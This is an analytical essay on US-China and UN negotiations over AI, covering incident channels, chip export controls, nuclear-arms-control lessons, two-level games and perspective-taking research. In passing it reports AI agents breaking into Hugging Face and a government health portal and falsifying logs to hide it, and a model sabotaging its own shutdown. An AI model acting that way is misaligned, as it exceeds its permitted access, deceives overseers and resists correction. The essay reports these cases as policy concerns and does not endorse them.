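# Negotiating internationally on AI: advancing national aims and identifying other states' legitimate concerns

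## What governments are negotiating about AI, and where

Governments are negotiating over how to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to share its benefits. The United States and China have the most influence in these negotiations. They are the frontier states, meaning the states whose companies build the most capable AI models, and they negotiate with each other at leaders' summits and, since September 2026, in their trade talks. Most other governments work through the United Nations or through joint statements with one partner at a time. The frontier states have so far exchanged pledges, opened a dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel, through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, but they have signed no treaty limiting what either may build.

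### What is on the table

The US-China talks have got furthest on accidents, including loss of control, where an AI system does things that its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that during a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely reason for one government to warn the other.

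Misuse is a separate subject because someone intends the harm. Both governments have reason to keep criminals and terrorists from using AI for attacks, but cooperating against them is harder than this shared interest suggests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks on the American side, complains of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His complaint leaves open who the attackers are, and a government that suspects the other of backing them will not agree to police the attacks jointly.

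Governments have made few public commitments on military AI, and these are short and concern human involvement in decisions to use force. Smaller states are also involved in the negotiations. In late November 2026, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules for military AI and a UN role in making them, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The ministers also called for continued dialogue on export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting technology abroad. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that produce advanced chips.

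The most money is at stake in chips and market access. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, and the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. This could hurt China, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. China also has leverage through minerals such as gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Both the forecast and the minerals are covered in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

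Capacity-building means helping states gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The United States and China hardly discuss it with each other, but it is a main theme at the UN. The proposed agenda for the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes "capacity gaps" and access to high-performance computing for developing countries, alongside safe and trustworthy AI.

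### The talks so far

- November 2023, Woodside, California. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024, Geneva. Officials of the two governments held such talks and announced no agreement.
- November 2024, Lima. Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, a pledge that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls.
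- May 2026, Beijing. President Donald Trump met Xi. At this summit and the next the two agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words that Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reports.
- July 2026, Geneva. The UN called all governments to its Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly had set up so that every country would have a seat in the discussion.
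- September 2026, New York. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade talks.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington. During Xi's state visit the two governments agreed on a continuing AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met again and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

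China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later reports often omit "under the trade mechanism", which wrongly implies that there were no earlier AI talks in Geneva. Negotiators can also tell from the phrase that the officials who handle tariffs now handle AI as well.

The White House and Chinese state media accounts of the Washington summit use different terms for AI but match on substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides would use that term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both accounts mention risks and benefits, an incident channel and another round, which the White House promised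 "by November" and Xinhua placed in November. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun added that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

The November round of the US-China AI dialogue probably did not take place at the Shenzhen summit, and it is unclear whether it took place at all. On 10 November Bessent said a coming dialogue in Shenzhen would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio telling reporters the same day that there had been technical-level conversations, but that he had nothing to announce and it was "still a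 work in progress". The leaders met on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still reported that the next dialogue was set for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* was the only news report to give the date as the 27th, and neither government is known to have confirmed that a session took place that day.

On 20 November, after Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" for AI, though he had long argued that regulation would help China win. He did not say what they would contain or give a date (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, which it said broke the leaders' understandings. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on mineral exports to the United States, so the trade truce holds for now. Trump and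 Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

### Positions, interests and the price of no deal

A position is what a government says it demands or refuses, and an interest is the need or aim behind it. Roger Fisher and William Ury, whose handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981) made this distinction standard, argued that the interests behind two directly opposed positions can still leave room for a deal.

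China's position on chips, for example, is to reject the American controls, which Guo called "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in remarks quoted in Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. The interest behind that position might be to get as much computing power as possible, soon, or to stop depending on a supply that a rival can cut off. There is evidence for both. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, because they want to build their own, which suggests that the aim is independence. But he has reasons to tell it that way, and Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The large share of computing power that Chinese firms were expected to rent abroad suggests that they simply want more of it. More American licences would partly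 meet a wish for computing power but would leave China dependent on a rival.

A government's walk-away alternative is what it can expect if there is no agreement. The better that alternative, the less the government will give up for a deal, so negotiators spend much of their time trying to estimate the other side's. The US government has not settled on an estimate of China's. Trump said on 20 November that if America did not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves", while Bessent judged the same day that they were probably many years behind. If Trump is right, offering access to American chips will win few concessions from Beijing, but it could win considerably more if Bessent is right.

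The zone of agreement is the set of terms that every party prefers to walking away. The next topic that Caixin's contributor proposes is what developers must do before release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments are negotiating how many days of safety testing each must require of its companies before they release a powerful model. One government thinks fewer than 30 days would catch too little to be worth a deal. The other would rather have no deal than delay its companies by more than 60 days. The zone runs from 30 to 60 days. Then companies in a third country start to catch up, so each day of delay does more harm to the second government's companies, and its limit drops to 20 days. There is now no zone of agreement, even though neither government has changed its mind about safety.

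Governments that do not wish to harm each other can still fail to agree because of a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Guo sees American controls as targeting China's high-tech industry. China responds by building its own chips, which American advocates of tighter controls can then cite to justify further controls. Reassurance can slow this cycle if both sides mainly want safety, but it helps a state that wants dominance, and the two cases can look much the same from outside.

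### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

Much writing on AI draws on governments' past experience of bargaining with rivals over nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings from failure and some bold precedents. This conclusion does not represent the view of the whole field, because Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so her sample leans towards writers who already found the analogy worthwhile.

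The Baruch Plan is the warning most relevant to present talks. In 1946 the United States proposed to the UN that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, attribute the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead as unfair. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers could agree on once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. The rivals could agree where they shared a danger, but they had to recognise it as shared, and several of the works in the review find no consensus on AI risk comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

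States controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build AI, so a government can promise only what it can make its companies do. Triolo told VOA that before an incident channel could work, Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. AI is also a general-purpose technology. Hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips and often the same models, so a limit on AI, unlike a missile treaty, may affect the rest of the economy. Hickey, drawing on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, argues that future agreements will depend on technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

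The hardest difference is that a lead in AI might prove decisive, or at least that governments might think so. This belief can prevent agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each side loses 15 points to accident risk if they race. An agreement would avoid that loss and divide the 100 points. If each government puts its own chance of winning at 50%, racing is worth 50 − 15 = 35 points to each, so many divisions would leave both better off. If each puts its own chance at 70%, racing looks worth 55 points to each. Together they would need more than 110 points to prefer an agreement, but there are only 100 to divide, so their confidence alone leaves no division that both would accept.

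A formal model by Stafford and colleagues, covered in Hatz's review, finds particular danger in races between closely matched competitors. The United States and China may now be in such a race. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports that he thinks September's modest results may already be near the most the relationship allows.

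Institutions are the part of nuclear governance that transfers least well to AI. Many authors have proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material, but according to most analyses in the review, that model is a poor fit for software that changes fast and leaves little to inspect. Some nuclear methods do partly apply. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can try to control them much as they control uranium. However, chips give off no radiation, and a trained model, once released, can spread without them. There are also nuclear precedents for cooperation on safety. Ding's study of American help to the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

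## Deciding what your own government wants and can accept

Before a delegation can bargain with a rival, it needs a mandate from its own government that sets out what to seek and how much it may concede. The officials who draft the mandate rank the country's interests, estimate what will happen without an agreement, and use that estimate to set the minimum terms the country will accept. They also have to win over the domestic ratifiers, meaning the ministries, legislators, companies and voters whose consent an agreement needs. These jobs overlap, since the ministries and companies that must consent later have often already been fighting over how to rank those interests.

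### Ranking interests that conflict

The American argument over selling AI chips to China shows that ranking priorities can be hard even for people who share a broad aim, in this case keeping the United States ahead. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to ship its H20, a chip well below the company's best, to Chinese customers. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett argued that without American chips China would make its own and might jump ahead. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, answered that Chinese firms needed such chips for frontier models and could not yet produce them at scale. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), which carried both views, also quoted Republican senator Todd Young, who found both arguments sensible and asked for measurable limits, such as on processing power, that officials would revise over time.

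Young's answer is the closest of these to a usable mandate. A negotiator whose only instruction is to protect the American lead cannot tell whether to accept a Chinese request for more chips in return for some promise on safety. The negotiator can answer if the instruction is that only chips below a stated processing power can be conceded.

Trade complicates the ranking further. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reports that the administration was relaxing its approach to export controls while it looked for leverage in trade talks, and that senators from both parties objected. The conflict returned in November 2026, when Trump's advisers urged him to act against companies they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), citing six unnamed sources, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard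 Lutnick warned this would "start a trade war with China". Lutnick's caution makes sense if calm trade relations matter more than denying China chips, and his colleagues' impatience makes sense if they matter less. It is hard to infer a settled ranking from Trump's response, because he approved the action but also said on 16 November that Lutnick may have held back to avoid angering China and that he was not thinking of replacing him.

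### From the walk-away alternative to the least acceptable terms

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over an incident channel. All the numbers here are invented, and all are yearly. There is a 10% chance of a serious AI incident, such as an agent from one country breaking into the other's power grid. If a government misreads the incident as an attack, the crisis costs each side 1,000. The chance of misreading is 20% without a channel and 5% with one. Each side's expected loss is therefore:

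- without a channel, 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20
- with a channel, 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5

Each government can expect to lose 20 if it walks away. The channel reduces that loss by 15, so neither should accept terms that impose a further loss of more than 15. Warning the other side does impose some loss, because it means disclosing facts about one's own systems. If that loss is 6 for A and 12 for B, both still gain from the channel.

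Now suppose A's companies are ahead and A expects the disclosures to help B catch up. A would then lose a lead worth 12, which would raise its total loss to 18.

| | A | B | A, if it also loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from the channel | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of disclosure | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Net result | +9 | +3 | −3 |

A will now refuse. B could offer compensation, but A would need more than 3 to benefit, and the channel is worth only 3 to B after B's own costs, so there is no zone of agreement.

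That result depends heavily on two estimates. If the lead were worth 8 instead of 12, A's cost would be 14 and it would sign without any compensation. If A put the yearly chance of an incident at 15% instead of 10%, the channel would save it 22.5, and it would sign even at a cost of 18. Officials may therefore disagree about whether to negotiate only because they disagree about how likely an incident is or how much a lead is worth. These two estimates also have the least evidence behind them, so an official can easily choose numbers that suit a policy.

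### Two-level games

Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the trade talks of the late 1970s, recalled spending as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) builds on this experience to describe international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both foreign counterparts and domestic groups, and a move that makes sense with one can be ruinous with the other.

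The central idea is the win-set, which Putnam defines as all the possible international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a straight vote for or against. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Putnam counts any domestic decision needed for an agreement to take effect as ratification, so a ministry that has to carry out a deal is a ratifier even if it holds no formal vote. Ratifiers must choose between the deal and no deal, because changing the deal would reopen the talks. Those who would lose little without a deal therefore accept fewer deals.

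A small win-set, the range of deals that would be approved at home, can help a negotiator. Take again the invented case of two governments negotiating over days of safety testing, where one wants at least 30 days and the other will accept at most 60. Suppose the first government's legislature announces that it will reject anything below 45. Any deal must now fall between 45 and 60 days, so the other government can no longer hold out for 30. But if the legislature insists on 70 days, no deal is possible, because the other government won't accept more than 60.

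During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Failing to secure domestic support can have severe consequences. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

A narrow mandate also makes the other side doubt that a negotiator can keep a promise. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator promises in good faith and then cannot deliver. In the 1960s American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A government that fears such a refusal will ask for more in return for its own concessions. So a negotiator does best to convince the other side that the proposed deal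 will pass and that a slightly worse one will not. President Jimmy Carter did this before the Bonn summit of 1978 by sending Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then explaining his own difficulties to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not lift price controls on American oil at once but could do so by 1981.

The Bonn summit also shows that disagreement at home can make a deal easier. Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices. In each government, a minority had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and foreign pressure helped it win. Putnam gives an example in which 45% of ratifiers would accept only deal X, 45% would accept only deal Y and 10% would accept either. Both deals have 55% support, so either could be ratified. In a more united country, where 90%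 would accept only X and 10% would accept either, only X could be ratified.

The theory has limits as a guide to tactics. Putnam found that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, so a government may misjudge a win-set that its plan depends on. He also begins by assuming that negotiators have no preferences of their own and simply want a deal that will pass at home. That assumption needs particular care when a president decides many of these matters himself. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, challenges the theory with archival research on the Vietnam talks.

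### Whose consent a chip deal needs in Washington

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. An understanding with China about chips might never go to a vote, but it would need the cooperation of the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces export controls. Events in 2026 suggest that Commerce can delay even a decision by the president.

The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of sending some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. On 13 November Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted export restrictions on the company for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). According to Caputo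 and Curi, Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and Commerce had still not acted six days after the last approval. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it. The department had not added any company to its trade blacklist in more than a year, according to CNN reporting cited in Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*, so the delay may reflect a wider policy rather than a decision about one company.

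Commerce then issued November's rule on renting chips abroad but disclaimed authorship. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign of a split between agencies. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented and thought the public quarrel sent China an ambiguous signal. Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026) reports that Commerce finally moved against Megaspeed on 23 November.

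An American promise on chips could stall inside the US government, so Chinese negotiators have reason to ask for proof of delivery before they give anything in return.

The two departments are close on some issues, though. On 20 November Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The departments have mainly disagreed about chips that reach Chinese users through third countries. Both would therefore probably support an American offer to keep selling older chips, but the Treasury, which wrote the new rule on rentals, would resist an offer to relax it.

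Washington's division of the work creates a further difficulty. Bessent handles the AI talks and, Mint reports, relations with China in general, but Lutnick's department administers the controls that China most wants changed. Putnam describes a similar problem in the negotiations over the law of the sea, where the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. The agency with the greatest interest in a subject usually takes the most extreme position on it, so if each agency sets the terms for its own subject, the combined package is almost sure to be unacceptable abroad. Someone has to be able to give up a little on one subject to gain on another, and in Washington at present only Trump can do that.

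Congress may soon narrow the mandate further. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that Lutnick will testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. He had withdrawn from an earlier date, and two Republican senators had threatened to compel him to appear. Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers have criticised Commerce for tightening its rules too slowly, so concessions on chips will probably become harder to defend at home. Bessent would then have less to offer He Lifeng, but could truthfully tell him that Congress would not accept more.

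### Companies as advisers and interested parties

Governments depend on AI companies for much of what they need to know before talks. The laboratories that build frontier models are best placed to estimate how long a safety test takes, or what a warning about an incident would reveal to a competitor. They also stand to lose money if they are delayed and to gain it if a rival has difficulties. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* reports that Bessent, who regards the laboratories' lead as a national defence, says they must have the best chips and "smart policy". A government that sees the laboratories as the country's defence will find it hard to separate their commercial needs from national ones.

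Laboratory leaders have sometimes made the strategic argument. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage as part of the case for racing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long pressed for the Chinese market to stay open. Caputo and Curi report that he largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on the United States. He may have been right, but Nvidia would profit from the policy either way. Lutnick faces questions about how far Huang and other executives influenced policy, according to Business Standard's *US Commerce Secretary faces Senate subpoena threat over Nvidia chip exports*.

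Government A in the example has the same problem. If the only estimate of its lead comes from the companies that hold the lead, they can stop the talks by saying 12 instead of 8. A can protect itself by asking firms with opposing interests. A chipmaker gains from exports, while a laboratory gains when its foreign competitors lack chips, so a claim both make deserves more weight than one made by either alone.

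Congress tried another remedy after the failure over the American Selling Price. A 1974 trade law guaranteed a straight vote on finished trade deals and set up committees through which companies advised the negotiators. Putnam thinks the committees drew interest groups into the process by showing them what their own demands would mean for the talks. AI companies already have a narrower way to give advice, because they can comment on November's chip rule for 60 days from its publication, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November.

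### Whether the leading state should negotiate at all

Some American analysts think their government should stay out of talks on limiting AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue first that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, that AI is a means of getting the power to shape one, and that an agreement about AI therefore cannot settle the conflict between the two countries.

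Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China would still favour AI arms control. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies do not. The second is that it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else while it speeds up. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see.

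Dodge and Hochberg support their argument with history. Germany openly violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping arms agreements. The American programme to share civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s sometimes ended up helping weapons programmes. They conclude that the United States should move as fast as it can and, with allies, deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could extend it to ten.

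In the example, they would argue that A would save less than the full 15 if its rival hid incidents, and they would value A's lead at far more than 12. Their argument is strongest against a cap on capabilities, because a side that cheated could leave the other behind for good. It is weaker against an incident channel, which doesn't restrict anyone's research.

Some of their evidence also counts against their own advice. They describe smuggled chips and Chinese customers renting restricted ones through the cloud, and infer that nobody could enforce an arms control regime. But the same leaks would weaken the export controls they recommend instead. They warn that AI models are developing "a mind of their own", citing tests in which a model sabotaged its own shutdown, yet they advise moving as quickly as possible. A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle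 section, including the passages on verification and shutdown, which may partly explain these inconsistencies.

Katzke and Futerman answered the general argument for racing earlier, in December 2024. They accept its premises that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But they argue that a nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the project succeeded. They think the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or believed that they could still win. Dodge and Hochberg's policy of maximum lead would take away that belief.

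Seeking a decisive advantage through AI carries other dangers besides the attack. AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, and Katzke and Futerman argue that its makers would be most likely to lose control of it during such rapid improvement. Even if a state kept control, the few people who commanded the system would have enormous power. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

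They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to, so good evidence of the other's restraint would be enough to stop the race. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that China's first preference is to race while America holds back. Neither pair of authors can show what Chinese leaders prefer.

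Katzke and Futerman seem too hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few ties to the wider economy. But the companies with the most capable models now sell them to businesses and the public, which fits Dodge and Hochberg's description better. Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive when they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary wish to stay ahead in technology. A government can keep its export controls and still agree not to pursue superintelligence, and it can certainly keep them while running an incident channel.

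Their argument also changes the calculation for government A, which counted its lead as a pure benefit worth 12. If holding the lead also brings A an expected loss of 5 (again an invented number) from sabotage, war or loss of control, the lead is worth only 7. By signing, A would lose that 7 plus the 6 for disclosure, a total of 13, and save 15, so it should sign.

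## Finding out what the other side is worried about

In the incident-channel example, government A knew that B would lose 12 from disclosure. Real negotiators have no such figure and must find out what the other side thinks it would lose, and why. If B fears that A would use the warnings to plan cyberattacks, A can offer to accept them without technical details. Secrecy would be a better offer if B fears public embarrassment.

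A delegation can begin by reading the laws, budgets and military doctrine that the other government writes for its own people, comparing what officials say at home and abroad, and noting which ministries the government sends to talks. It can then ask about the concerns this evidence suggests, officially and through unofficial experts, and restate the answers until the other side accepts the wording. These methods can show that a government really holds a fear, but not whether the fear is legitimate.

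### Reading from a distance

Laws show what a government thought worth forbidding when it wrote them, but its concerns may since have changed. According to research by the group Concordia AI, described in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), Chinese concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do as companies release AI agents. An American who read only China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values", would miss this change and conclude that Beijing worries mainly about what chatbots say on politics.

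Concordia also found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Over the past year, though, only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any of their releases. The papers are good evidence of researchers' worries, but much weaker evidence of what worries companies or ministers.

It helps to read these texts in the original. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose one, and an English reader may mistake a sentence about national security for one about accidents.

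A government's spending depends on what it can get as well as what it wants. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that China has steered its computing power towards uses in particular industries, while American companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Most insiders whom the newspaper consulted think this guidance shows what Beijing really wants. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts it, saying that China did not choose to fall behind and that the heads of its top laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power. The same spending fits a government that does not want AGI and one that does not yet have the computing power to pursue it. These two governments would have different fears about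 a limit on AGI, so a negotiator needs more than the budget to work out which one they are dealing with.

Military doctrine, the official guidance on how armed forces would fight, tends to overstate what a government fears, because planners prepare for the worst case even when they think it unlikely. Foreign readers can also read a plan for fighting a war as a sign that the government wants to start one.

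Officials often say different things at home and abroad, so a negotiator who follows only a foreign ministry's statements may miss what the government is worried about. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. At about the same time a foreign ministry spokesperson, responding to an American debate about AI safety, accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an American official who said the spy chief's article matched private thinking in Xi's government.

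Statements made at home are also distorted. A security service gains money and powers when leaders feel threatened, and Chinese officials know that Americans read their articles. A Chinese analyst would have similar trouble interpreting statements from Washington, where Trump rejected calls to slow AI down only weeks after parts of his administration had come to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models.

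An internal spending plan can be much better evidence of a government's fears than its diplomats' statements, because a government that lacked a fear would seldom write it into the plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American negotiator thinks there is a 50% chance that China really holds a certain fear. Chinese diplomats would voice the fear abroad 90% of the time if it were real, and still 75% of the time if it were not, since voicing it may win concessions. Hearing it from a diplomat therefore raises the negotiator's estimate only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.375), or about 55%. Now suppose the fear appears instead in an internal spending plan, which would happen 60% of the time if the fear were real and 15% if it were not. The estimate rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.075), or 80%.

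The ministries in a delegation suggest what kind of problem the government thinks AI is. An arms control department will probably treat it as a weapons problem, while a trade ministry will probably focus on markets. But a ministry may be there because it won a dispute within its own government, and many ministries have several responsibilities.

### Why asking works better than imagining

People often try to understand an opponent by imagining the situation from the opponent's side, which psychologists call perspective-taking. Many scholars hope that leaders who do this will avoid security dilemmas, and *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that the idea informed the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations. Abbe (2026) advises American officials who deal with China to avoid mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks as they do. But she warns that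 using perspective-taking to avoid it has risks.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), which reports three studies with students on business courses. In the first two, pairs bargained over the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller needed a job after a long sailing trip and the buyer needed managers, so the students could reach a deal if they discovered that a lower price plus a job offer would suit both.

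The first study used 70 students. Pairs who scored higher on a questionnaire about their tendency to take others' perspectives were more likely to find the deal. In the second, with 152 students, the researchers gave the buyers different instructions. Some were to think about the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes, others about the seller's feelings, and the rest about their own role. The share of pairs that reached a deal was:

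- 76% when buyers considered the seller's thoughts
- 54% when they considered the seller's feelings
- 39% when they considered their own role

The difference between buyers who considered the seller's thoughts and buyers who focused on their own role was large enough to rule out chance, but the difference between buyers who considered the seller's thoughts and those who considered the seller's feelings was not. Sellers were happiest with buyers who had considered their feelings.

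In the third study, 146 students negotiated a job offer with eight terms, some of which mattered more to one side than the other. Pairs in which the recruiter considered the candidate's thoughts averaged a combined 12,150 points out of a possible 13,200, compared with 10,961 when the recruiter considered only their own role. Recruiters who considered the candidate's thoughts also scored higher themselves. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings conceded more, and the extra points in their deals went mostly to the candidates.

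*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether taking another person's perspective helps people understand that person better. In 25 experiments, people judged things such as emotions from faces, whether a smile was fake, and a spouse's preferences. Perspective-taking made them slightly less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.23). They relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

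The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements of opinion. Those who used any method they liked got an average of 4.90 exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life got 3.95. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.60. People who could ask about only half of the statements improved only on that half. Those who had asked were right about twice as often as the rest but were hardly more confident.

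If perspective-taking does not improve accuracy, it may have helped the students find deals in another way. Eyal and colleagues suggest that it may have made them more willing to cooperate. It may also have led them to ask better questions. The petrol station buyers had up to 50 minutes to talk to the seller, while the couples who only imagined their partner's perspective could not ask anything. Galinsky and colleagues note that no deal was possible unless the buyer drew out the seller's plans.

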